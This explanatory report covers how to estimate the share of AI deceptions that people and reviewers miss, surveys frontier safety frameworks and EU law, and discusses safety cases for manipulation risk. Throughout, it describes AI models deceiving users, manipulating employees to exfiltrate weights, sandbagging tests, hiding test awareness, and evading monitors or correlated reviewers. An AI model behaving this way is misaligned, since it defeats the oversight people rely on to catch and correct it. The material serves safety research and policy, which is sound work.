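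The maintainer also had advantages that most chatbot users lack. He could inspect the code itself, regardless of who vouched for it, and his role included refusing suspicious changes. A customer who asks a chatbot about a pension may have no comparable evidence to check and no other reader to warn them.

Automated monitoring may not fill the gap. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) write in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that Anthropic's monitor, which checks records after the event, would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour in a separate incident at Anthropic, because the model's written reasoning would have seemed to justify its actions, although it was invalid. A reviewer who relies on the model's explanations could miss the problem for the same reason.

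### The missing denominator

Incident reports don't show the total number of deceptions, which is the denominator of a miss rate, because they include only the cases that someone noticed. A company that has found 20 deceptions would have the same list of incidents whether there were 25 in total, a miss rate of 20%, or 2,000, a miss rate of 99%.

The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines cases where Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. This is a different problem from deceiving users, but it is just as hard to count. The company first searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents. In August 2026 it found a fourth, from January, in records that the first search had left out. It then searched about 481 million records and found the same four incidents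 and no others as serious.

Capture-recapture estimates how many cases nobody has found. Ecologists use it to count animals, such as the fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked. If most are, the first catch must have included most of the fish in the lake.

Suppose two reviewers independently read the same set of chatbot conversations. Reviewer A finds 30 deceptive cases and reviewer B finds 20, of which 12 are on both lists. A has found 12 of B's 20 cases, or 60%. If A also found 60% of all the cases, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. The general formula is:

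estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = (30 × 20) ÷ 12 = 50

Together the reviewers found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different cases, and both missed an estimated 12 more. By this estimate, A missed 40% of the cases, B missed 60%, and the pair missed 24%. The estimated total of 50 is uncertain because there are so few cases, and one common method gives a 95% interval of roughly 42 to 69.

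The method assumes that the reviewers miss cases independently. If some cases are hard for everyone, both reviewers will mostly find the same easy ones. The large overlap makes it look as though they have found most of the cases, so the estimate is too low. The table shows how 100 deceptive cases could produce the same results as the 50 in the example.

| Type of case | True number | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Missed by both |
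|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 16 | 14 | 11 | 1 |
| Hard | 80 | 14 | 6 | 1 | 61 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 20 | 12 | 62 |

Within each type, the reviewers' misses are unrelated, apart from rounding. But the company sees only the totals of 30, 20 and 12, so it would conclude that about 12 cases had escaped, when the real number was 62. Cases too subtle for anyone to find would be worse still, because they would not affect the estimate at all.

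Such shared difficulty occurs in practice. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people saw the same displays twice. For one type of display, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected from random lapses. Different people also tend to overlook the same cases, as the auditors did in the sabotage experiment by Shenoy and colleagues.

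Anthropic's wider search has the same weakness. AI did much of the work in both this search and the earlier one, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that the first stage of the wider search had flagged, so both searches could have missed an incident that looks harmless to Claude. A capture-recapture estimate could therefore be too low. It would put the number of remaining incidents at or near zero, because the wider search found all four known incidents again.

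The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on financial advice and the other on health, they will find few of the same cases even if each finds nearly everything in her own area. False alarms also raise the estimate, because reviewers who wrongly flag different honest answers will have longer lists but no more cases in common.

A company can plant deceptions, from obvious to subtle, among the conversations and see whether both reviewers miss the same ones. If they do, it should treat the estimate of 12 undetected cases as a minimum. A third reviewer would help only if she uses a different method, such as checking the chatbot's claims against outside records while the others look for suspicious wording.

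## What safety frameworks and law now ask for, and where a miss rate would fit

Google and Meta both updated their frontier safety frameworks in April 2026, and neither limits how often people may miss a model's deception. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Anthropic's policy of May 2025, and the European Union's AI Act and accompanying code of practice don't set such a limit either. Several of these documents contain numbers, but those numbers measure how models behave. A few also make detection part of a rule, without setting a numerical threshold for it.

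### Google's thresholds for manipulation and stealth

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has one capability threshold for manipulation, which Google calls exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI. It does not specify how large a change must be to count as substantial.

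This threshold does not depend on whether people notice the manipulation. A model could reach it by openly talking people into ruinous investments, but not by deceiving every user about something trivial.

Detection matters more to the security that Google recommends for such a model. The company recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, but not the stricter measures it recommends for models that could automate AI research. One reason is that manipulation does its harm slowly. Another is "the viability of social defenses", meaning society's ability to protect itself against large-scale misuse. Google cites no measurement of those defences. If people nearly always miss a model's deception, social defences are a weaker reason for forgoing the stricter measures.

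Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. Google set one for weapons such as biological agents and one for stealth, but none for manipulation. A model that deceived many users out of small sums might therefore do significant harm without reaching any level in the framework.

These new levels are separate from Google's alert thresholds, which can be based on expert judgement as well as test results. If a model sets off an alert but Google judges the risk acceptable and the capability threshold still distant, its response may include updating the alert threshold.

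The previous version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is the closest any of these companies has come to a threshold based on failed detection. It had two illustrative levels for "instrumental reasoning", roughly a model's ability to work out which steps, such as avoiding a monitor, would serve its goal. At Level 1, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, Google cannot rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. At Level 2, Google "cannot detect or rule out" that risk even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. Google suggested an automated monitor for Level 1 and only further research for Level 2.

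Version 3.1 does not include Level 2. It makes Level 1 the tracked level for stealth and gives it formal rules for accepting risk, which neither level had in 2025. Both levels concern Google's own oversight, so neither would have applied to a chatbot that deceived only its customers.

Testing "rule out" also requires a maximum acceptable miss rate, which Google has not published. A monitor that catches all of 100 planted attempts at deception could still have a true miss rate of nearly 4%. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member of the research group GovAI, calls the definition of the stealth level "notably vague" and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model has reached that level.

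Even if Google did set a numerical threshold, a bad result might not block a release. When Google judges a model's remaining risk, it may consider what rival models can already do. If a competitor's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. Two companies whose models deceived people equally well could each cite the other's model to justify a release.

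### Why OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not track manipulation

OpenAI once had a threshold for persuasion. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, and rated a model's risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical. A model rated medium for persuasion could write text about as persuasive as an ordinary news article. One rated high would have almost unmatched power to persuade individuals, and one rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI would not release a model that still rated high after safeguards. In August 2024, it rated GPT-4o's written persuasion as just reaching medium.

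These levels compared a model's influence with that of human writers. They didn't depend on whether readers recognised what the model was doing, so a miss rate would not have determined the rating.

OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. It wanted to track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. The new framework listed sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research topics, without the thresholds that apply to tracked risks.

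Critics thought this was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune it made little sense to downgrade deception while models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology and media, told the magazine persuasion could be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments.

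Persuasion fits OpenAI's criterion of measurability better than its criteria of severity and speed. Google DeepMind has since measured persuasion in thousands of people, but nobody has shown that chatbot conversations cause sudden, irreversible harm on a large scale. The critics' strongest objection is therefore that OpenAI's criteria leave out harm that builds up gradually across many users.

No version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy up to May 2025 had a threshold for persuasion. In a note to the October 2024 version, the company acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but said it did not yet understand the ability well enough to make commitments about it. Anthropic looks for deception before release, for instance with the audit that Treutlein and colleagues tested, but that audit doesn't involve users. According to the GovAI commentary, Anthropic has since committed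 to publishing Risk Reports and seeking outside review of them under certain conditions.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, but has no category for manipulation. Its criteria resemble OpenAI's. A risk must be plausible, catastrophic, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta leaves harms that unfold gradually to its other safety processes.

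Deception still appears under other headings. Meta's list of abilities that could enable a serious cyberattack includes writing personalised phishing messages on a massive scale "with a high success rate". The success rate is how often people fail to protect themselves, but Meta doesn't say how high it would have to be. Meta treats large-scale scams as a separate cyber risk, and its example abilities for that risk are moving money and running thousands of fake accounts, rather than fooling the victim.

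Under loss of control, Meta tests whether a model can carry out a hidden task alongside its assigned one, and whether it can do so without a monitor noticing. Meta's example limits for models that reach certain levels of ability are a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on the Agent Misalignment test.

MASK first asks a model a neutral question to find out what it believes. It then pressures the model to say something else and checks whether the two answers match. If Meta's score is the share of honest answers, a model could pass while lying in up to 60% of the cases scored. No person judges whether the lies are believable, so the limit restricts how often a model lies but not how often people believe it.

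For a safeguard in biology, Meta gives the example of requiring a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time under each of a range of typical attacks. Meta could set a limit on undetected deception in the same form, with one figure for ordinary conditions and another for a model that someone has tuned to deceive.

### Lines proposed by researchers

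After companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to define intolerable risks, several research groups suggested ways to do so. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues at Berkeley (2025) treated deception separately from persuasion and recommended setting the threshold for intolerable risk at a model that substantially and persistently deceives its evaluators. They also advised developers to leave a margin of safety, compare each risk with a suitable base case, and accept "good, not perfect" thresholds rather than wait for certainty.

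A developer would struggle to apply this line to a model already in use, because evaluators do not know when a model is successfully deceiving them. The developer would need a test with known answers, like the sandbagging game run by the UK AI Security Institute. Even in that game, whether a model crossed the line would depend on how "persistent" is defined, because the auditors missed a different sandbagging model in each phase and neither model deceived them throughout.

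Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) proposes numerical thresholds. It uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for risks that should halt development or release. A model crosses the yellow line for persuasion if it shifts opinions in more than 60% of conversations.

The laboratory tested this with 8,913 people, each of whom discussed three topics, such as nuclear energy or a ban on disposable plastics. They rated their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after a conversation of more than five turns. The model had secret instructions to move them towards the opposite view, and any movement that way counted as a success. The researchers repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini model in place of the human participants.

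| Persuading model | Shifted people's opinions | Shifted the AI participant's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 93.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4% | 85.6% |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.7% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.2% | 61.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 47.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% |
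| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.1% | 49.1% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the threshold with people, but eight of the ten models crossed it with the AI participant. GPT-4o ranked second from the bottom with people and second from the top with the AI. A developer that replaced human participants with a model to save money could restrict the wrong products.

The human figures are also hard to interpret as risk. The laboratory reports no control group, and its scoring counts a change from 5 to 6 the same as one from 1 to 10. People who began at 1 could only stay there or move in the direction that counted as success, so careless second answers would have inflated the rate. The researchers chose the 60% line after seeing the results and did not derive it from any estimate of harm. The line is also not a miss rate, because they did not ask participants whether they had noticed the steering.

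The laboratory's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), tested ten newer models on an AI participant and reported no new human results. The models shifted the participant's opinion in 82% to 99% of conversations. All ten were far above the 60% line, so it no longer separates more persuasive models from less persuasive ones.

To test for dishonesty, the laboratory used MASK and set its yellow line at 40%, the figure Meta later chose as an example. Every model tested in 2025 passed, with scores from 45% to 94%. To test for sandbagging, the laboratory told models to get a specified share of questions wrong and converted the results into a safety score, with a yellow line at 0.4. The 2025 report describes two models as close to that line, but the formula printed there cannot give a score below about 0.85. This suggests a misprint, and outsiders cannot use the formula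 to check the ratings.

The laboratory set no numerical red line for persuasion or deception. It argued that one short conversation cannot show whether a model could manipulate people on a mass scale, and that a red line for deception needs expert judgement as well as scores.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta declined, so it must show compliance another way.

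Signatories must assess four risks for every such model, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It specifically mentions long conversations and cases where people are unaware of the influence or could not reasonably detect it. A company would struggle to assess whether people could detect the influence without some evidence of what they do detect.

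The code leaves the limit to each company, which must define its own levels of risk in advance. These levels must be measurable, and at least one must be a level that the company's models have not yet reached. The company may base them on a model's abilities, its tendencies, estimates of risk or other suitable measures. It could therefore use a miss rate or, as Google does, changes in belief. It must also leave a safety margin, report its reasoning to the EU's AI Office and keep monitoring the model after release. A company that has signed the code must assess manipulation even if its main framework does not track it.

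These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 5 of the Act goes further and bans some manipulation outright. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and breaches can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and meet several further conditions:

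- The technique materially distorts people's behaviour, whether or not anyone intended it to.
- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A separate clause bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a similarly harmful way.

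A high miss rate would help show that people could not make an informed decision, but it would not prove the ban's other conditions. A shop that used the bookselling chatbot tested by Salvi and colleagues would probably fall outside the ban, because buying the wrong e-book does little harm. A low miss rate would not be a complete defence, because the Act's introductory text says the ban can also cover techniques people are aware of but cannot resist.

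California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report certain incidents to the state. One reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

### Four places for a miss rate

A miss rate could define a capability threshold, such as Google's level for manipulation or one of the risk levels in the EU code. The rate depends on the participants as well as the model, so every model would need to be tested on similar participants, with the same warning, share of deceptive cases and false-alarm rate. Each test would need to follow a serious effort to make the model deceive well. Google's threshold concerns changed beliefs and behaviour, so the test would also have to record how many people both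 missed the deception and acted on it.

Google's comparison with a world without generative AI raises another problem. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, Bond and DePaulo's average d′ implies that people already miss about 92% of human lies, so a model that nobody caught could raise the miss rate by only eight percentage points. Most of the added harm would come from the number of people a model can talk to at once, which a miss rate doesn't measure.

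An **alert threshold** can be based on a less rigorous test, because crossing it leads only to closer study. The test must be cheap enough to repeat for each major version and precise enough to show a change. Suppose a company would refuse to release a model with a miss rate of 80% and thinks the rate could rise by ten points before its next test. If the test is accurate to within five points, the alert threshold should be no higher than 65%. Achieving that accuracy would take about 350 people, each judging one deceptive case, plus others judging honest cases to measure false alarms.

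As **proof that a safeguard works**, a miss rate is useful only in comparison with another. The company would randomly give some people the safeguard, such as a warning label or a lie detector, and compare them with people who didn't have it. Suppose a label cuts the miss rate from 60% to 40% while false alarms rise from 10% to 22%. Sensitivity (d′) is about 1.03 in both groups, so the label has made people more suspicious but no better at telling deceptive answers from honest ones. The label might still be worthwhile if deception is common and false alarms do little harm. The company would also need to repeat the test with a model that tries to defeat the safeguard, like the one Pfründer and colleagues used.

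**Monitoring after release** would show whether the miss rate measured in the laboratory still holds. Incident reports leave out undetected cases, so the company would have to plant deceptions in the material its reviewers check. It would also have to decide when to repeat the test with users. Google decides whether a new version needs a full assessment partly from its size and its scores on general benchmarks. If a company tested people again only when benchmark scores rose, it could miss a change like the one Wen and colleagues found, in which models became more misleading but hardly more capable.

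## How a safety case could use human detection results

Wherever a framework uses a miss rate, the rate can't show that a model is safe to release without the supporting argument of a safety case. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) describes how to build a safety case for a model that a company uses internally. The danger the paper addresses is that the model manipulates employees, for instance into helping it copy its weights (the numbers that make up the model) to an outside computer.

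### From a human study to a claim about safety

Dassanayake and colleagues arrange the safety case as a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim is about an outcome, such as that the model has at most perhaps a one-in-a-million chance per year of copying its weights out of the company. The claims below it are narrower, for example one that the model will not do this by hacking and another that it will not do so by manipulating an employee. The arguments are the reasons the narrower claims support the broader one, and the evidence is at the bottom of the tree.

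A developer can support the claim about manipulation with an inability argument, that the model could not succeed even if it tried. The alternatives are a control argument, that safeguards would stop an attempt, and a trustworthiness argument, that the model would not try.

The table shows how a human study could fit into an inability argument.

| Part of the tree | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot manipulate an employee into giving it restricted access. |
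| Argument | It fails at realistic versions of the task, so it would also fail at work. |
| Evidence | In a study with human participants, nobody gave the model access. |
| Conditions | The model did its best, the participants resembled employees, and the tasks covered the ways it might manipulate them. |

Buhl and colleagues write that a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, so the developer has to show that conditions like these hold. It is easy to leave out the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise an earlier template for AI safety cases because it places evidence directly beneath a claim about cyberattacks without explaining why the evidence is enough. A developer would make the same mistake by writing "nobody was fooled in 5,000 conversations" under "the model cannot manipulate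 people".

Dassanayake and colleagues also outline a suitable study. An employee works on an ordinary task, such as debugging code, with an AI assistant whose hidden aim requires her to do one specific thing, such as reveal a password or run a command that only she has permission to run. The request should be suspicious enough that she wouldn't agree without manipulation, but not so outrageous that nobody ever would. The test ends if she does it, so researchers can count the assistant's successes without asking what she noticed. When they proposed this study in July 2025, nobody had tested a leading model this way in a realistic setting.

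Such a study measures how often manipulation succeeds, which is different from a miss rate. A developer who has only detection results also needs to argue, with separate evidence, that people who notice a deception refuse to go along with it.

### Showing that a model almost never succeeds

As an example of a standard for the inability argument, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. To find out how large a study this requires, suppose the true success rate is exactly 0.1%. Each conversation then has a 99.9% chance of ending in failure for the model, and the chance that *n* independent conversations all end in failure is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. That chance must be no more than 1%:

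0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 4,602.9

The company therefore needs 4,603 independent conversations with no successes. If it wants to allow one success, it needs about 6,640. It has to choose one of these plans before it starts. If it planned for 4,603 conversations and continued to 6,640 only after seeing a success, a model with a 0.1% success rate would have a 1.6% chance of passing instead of 1%.

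| Independent conversations | Successes | Upper limit on the success rate, at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 4.5% |
| 600 | 0 | 0.76% |
| 4,603 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 4,603 | 1 | 0.14% |
| 6,640 | 1 | 0.10% |

A study of 600 conversations would be larger than the 421-person chatbot group in Google DeepMind's trial of Gemini 3 Pro. Even if the model never succeeded, the study could only show that its success rate was below about 0.76%, which is more than seven times the limit.

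A model also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that succeeds in 0.05% of conversations, half the permitted rate, would have only a 10% chance of completing 4,603 conversations without a success. For an 80% chance of passing, it would have to succeed in only about one in 20,000 conversations. The company would also have to repeat the study for each task. Dassanayake and colleagues recommend separate tests for incentives (such as bribes and threats), persuasion and deception, so even one task of each type would take 13,809 conversations.

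Passing this test would not establish the claim at the top of the tree. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, a model that makes a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If one success is enough for the weights to leave the company, then to keep the yearly chance of that to one in a million, the company would have to expect no more than one attempt every thousand years. It therefore also needs evidence about how often the model would try, or safeguards that stop most attempts.

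### Several conversations with each person

Recruiting 4,603 people is expensive, so a company might ask 460 people to have ten conversations each. But these conversations are not independent, because a person who resists the model once is more likely than average to resist it again. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which the number of conversations has to grow:

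design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of conversations per person and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of two conversations with the same person. If ρ is 0, a person's first result doesn't help predict her second. If ρ is 1, all her results are the same, so ten conversations provide no more information than one. With ten conversations per person and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The company would need about 12,900 conversations with 1,290 people, which is far fewer people than 4,603 but nearly three times as many conversations.

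Detection studies often collect many answers from each participant. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), 136 people gave 20 responses each, 2,720 in total, when asked to spot AI-generated images in legal evidence. If each person's responses had a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the design effect would be 4.8, so the 2,720 responses would be equivalent to about 567 independent ones.

A company that hopes to see no successes won't be able to estimate the correlation from its results if it gets none, because every conversation will have ended the same way. It would have to estimate the correlation from an easier test in which the model sometimes succeeds, and assume that it is similar in the real test. The formula is also only a rough guide when successes are this rare.

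### Why detection cannot support an inability claim

The inability argument would be straightforward if people noticed nearly every deception. To miss only 0.1% of deceptions while wrongly flagging 5% of honest answers, they would need a d′ of about 4.7. The players tested by Candussio and colleagues had a d′ of about 0.24 and picked the wrong chatbot in 43.4% of games. The two coders in the *AI Watchdog* study did better, but their d′ was still only about 3.2. A model that fooled people in 43.4% of conversations would have a 0.3% chance of fooling no one in ten conversations, so a study planned for 4,603 would fail almost at once.

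Phishing drills suggest that the 0.1% limit is strict for actions as well as detection. The least effective email in the UC San Diego Health drills drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, 18 times the limit, although staff knew that drills took place. People may be more careful with a password than with a link, so a model asking for a password might succeed less often. But to meet the limit, employees would have to resist an AI assistant far better than these employees resisted a weak phishing email.

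In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues thought that safety cases for the models of the time could rely on inability, because those models probably couldn't carry out advanced manipulation attacks. Models may still be unable to win over an engineer through a long campaign, since a person who believes a lie might still refuse to hand over the weights. The developer would have to show this by measuring what people do, because it can't argue that they would notice the deception.

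Developers have already stopped relying on some inability arguments. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic mostly assumed that the model could perform the harmful tasks covered in the report if nobody monitored it and it could keep trying. Anthropic's case depended more on whether the model could perform them secretly and reliably.

### A claim about reviewers

A company that can't show that its model is unable to deceive people might instead claim that its reviewers catch at least 90% of the model's deceptions. This claim belongs in a control argument. The company can test it by planting deceptive answers among those the reviewers check. If the reviewers' true catch rate were 90%, they would catch 29 out of 29 only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), so catching all 29 supports the claim with 95% confidence. If they miss one, they need to catch 45 out of 46 for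 the same confidence.

| | The model almost never succeeds | The reviewers catch most deceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Success rate below 0.1% | Catch rate of at least 90% |
| Confidence | 99% | 95% |
| Cases needed with no failures | 4,603 | 29 |
| Cases needed with one failure | About 6,640 | 46 |

The reviewer test is smaller mainly because its claim is much weaker. Raising the confidence to 99% would increase the number of planted cases only from 29 to 44. A company that makes this claim accepts that up to one deception in ten may get past its reviewers, and has to argue separately that the resulting harm would be tolerable.

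Reviewers could pass by flagging every answer, so the company must also include honest answers in the test. By the same arithmetic, if reviewers flag none of 29 honest answers, the company can be 95% confident that their false-alarm rate is below 10%.

Good reviewers may still fail the test. A team that catches 95% of deceptions would catch all 29 only 23% of the time, and a team that catches 99% would do so 75% of the time. The evidence so far gives little reason to assume reviewers are this good. The *AI Watchdog* coders caught 88% of fairly simple manipulative turns, and the auditors of sabotaged research did much worse. The auditor who tested Anthropic's process found all three saboteurs, but that result is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 37%.

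Ordinary users can add only a little to this protection. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of deceptions and users miss 92% of those that reach them, which is the rate estimated earlier from the RogueAI games. If their misses were unrelated, together they would miss 9.2%, compared with 10% for the reviewers alone.

Users' reports may be more useful when a model repeats the same deception to many people. If 8% of users flag a false claim, the chance that at least one of 50 users will flag it is 98%. But if users also flag 5% of honest claims, the chance that at least one of 50 will flag an honest claim is 92%. A company would therefore have to compare the share of users who flag each claim, and need reports from several hundred users to distinguish 8% from 5% reliably.

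### What could defeat the argument

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use "defeater" to mean information that casts doubt on any part of a safety case. They examined a small fragment of a case about cyberattacks, whose seven parts all had to be true. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95.

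Suppose a safety case has seven parts, one of which is the human study, and the developer is 95% confident in each of the other six. If doubts about the parts are unrelated, the developer's overall confidence can't exceed about 74%, even if the study is perfect. A larger study may therefore not help much, and the developer would gain more by checking the assumptions around it.

Barrett and colleagues use "confidence" to mean a degree of belief that a claim is true. The 99% from a human study means only that a model at or above the limit would have at most a 1% chance of passing. A developer can't directly use that 99% as its confidence in one part of the case, because that confidence should also depend on how plausible the claim was before the study.

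Developers who write a safety case for their own model have a motive to find it safe, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders look for defeaters too. They give the example of an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system.

Feakins and colleagues object more generally to safety cases that depend on tests of a finished model. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They also object to turning safety-case arguments into fixed standards, since a safety case is supposed to change as evidence arrives. A developer could partly address these objections by running smaller human studies during training, changing the training if people start to miss more deceptions, and revising the case after release. Anthropic made such a revision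 in 2026, raising its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Weak elicitation

A model may fail to manipulate participants only because the testers didn't draw out its full ability. Developers usually train models not to manipulate people, so Dassanayake and colleagues suggest testing a version trained only to follow instructions, training the model further to manipulate, or searching for prompts that overcome its refusals. One prompt can make a large difference, as when instructions to adopt a persona raised GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test from 36% to 73%.

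No search can prove that a better prompt doesn't exist, but the developer can report how much effort it spent and whether the model's success rate was still rising when it stopped. It should also separate the search from the final study. If it divided 4,603 conversations equally among ten prompts and saw no successes, it could only show that each prompt's success rate was below about 1%. It would do better to compare prompts in small trials, then test the strongest one with 4,603 new people. AI participants would make the search cheaper, but Shanghai AI Laboratory's results suggest that they could lead the developer to the wrong prompt, since GPT-4o ranked near the top with an AI participant and near the bottom with people.

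### Sandbagging and test awareness

A model that recognises a test may deliberately fail it to avoid further restrictions. Dassanayake and colleagues consider this especially worrying in tests of manipulation, because hiding an ability from evaluators is itself a form of manipulation. Deliberate failure could also make the inability argument circular, which is a fault on Barrett and colleagues' checklist. The test is meant to show that the model can't fool people, but the developer can trust the result only if the model isn't fooling the testers.

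Models don't always reveal in writing that they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used the internal activity of six open models to distinguish test questions from ordinary user messages. The AUC was above 0.7 in every model at the part of the network where the method worked best. Yet an AI judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions. Some of the internal difference may reflect style, since benchmark questions rarely look like user messages. Even so, a lack of written signs is poor evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise treats written signs of awareness as a lower bound on actual awareness.

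Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing written reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which such changes had at most small effects on the answers of open models. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, misaligned actions sometimes became more likely when Anthropic suppressed test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

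Models can also underperform on request. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that models with stronger reasoning and instruction-following were more prone to do so in Shanghai AI Laboratory's sandbagging test, described earlier. The test doesn't show how often models would underperform without being told to.

Dassanayake and colleagues suggest several checks, including varying the setting and the signs that the model is being monitored, then looking for sudden improvements. Testers can also add random noise to the model's weights. A model that lacks an ability should get steadily worse, while a sandbagging model may improve at first because the noise disrupts its attempt to fail. Each check needs more participants, though not thousands. If noise raised the success rate to 5%, about 60 conversations would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Dassanayake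 and colleagues warn that none of these checks can give complete assurance.

Testers can also make the test harder to recognise. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could probably recognise some tests of its secrecy. The company considered sandbagging unlikely but could not rule it out. Those tests put the secret task in the prompt, which looks artificial. Anthropic suggested training a hidden goal into the model instead, so that testers could observe it during realistic use. The same method could work in a human study, where the participants' messages would already be real.

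Sandbagging also undermines a claim about reviewers if the tested model writes the planted deceptions and makes them easy to catch. The company can reduce this risk by having people or a different model write some of the deceptions.

### Unrealistic participants and planted cases

A human study supports a safety case only if its participants resemble the people in the covered deployment who could prevent harm by detecting deception, and are similarly unsuspecting. Dassanayake and colleagues say that people who know they are in a manipulation study are harder to persuade, but they cite a paper on the Hawthorne experiments, which studied factory workers' productivity. Levine's work on suspicion and lie detection is more relevant support.

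An ethics board might not let the developer conceal everything from participants. The developer can instead tell them about the main task but not the assistant's hidden aim, and explain the deception afterwards. Dassanayake and colleagues therefore treat secrecy about the hidden aim as the minimum. They also want similar results across different tasks, tools and participants before a developer applies them to real use.

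Planted deceptions can also be unrealistic. Suppose reviewers catch 99% of the easier half of a model's real deceptions and 50% of the harder half. Their overall catch rate is 74.5%, well short of the 90% standard. But if the company plants only easy cases, the reviewers have a 75% chance of catching all 29 and appearing to meet the standard.

To guard against this, the company could plant 29 cases of each kind of deception it is worried about and make a separate claim for each kind. Copying real deceptions that someone has already discovered would make the cases more realistic, but would over-represent the ones that are easy to find. The company could also ask people who haven't seen the answers to sort planted deceptions from real ones. If they can, the reviewers may be responding to signs that a case is planted, and the company would then learn little about real deception from the reviewers'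 catch rate.

### Reviewers who miss the same cases

A company may try to reach a 90% catch rate by combining reviewers who could not reach it alone. If two reviewers each miss 40% of deceptions and their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

0.4² + ρ × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.16 + 0.24ρ

With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 28%. With a correlation of 1, the second reviewer adds nothing and the figure stays at 40%.

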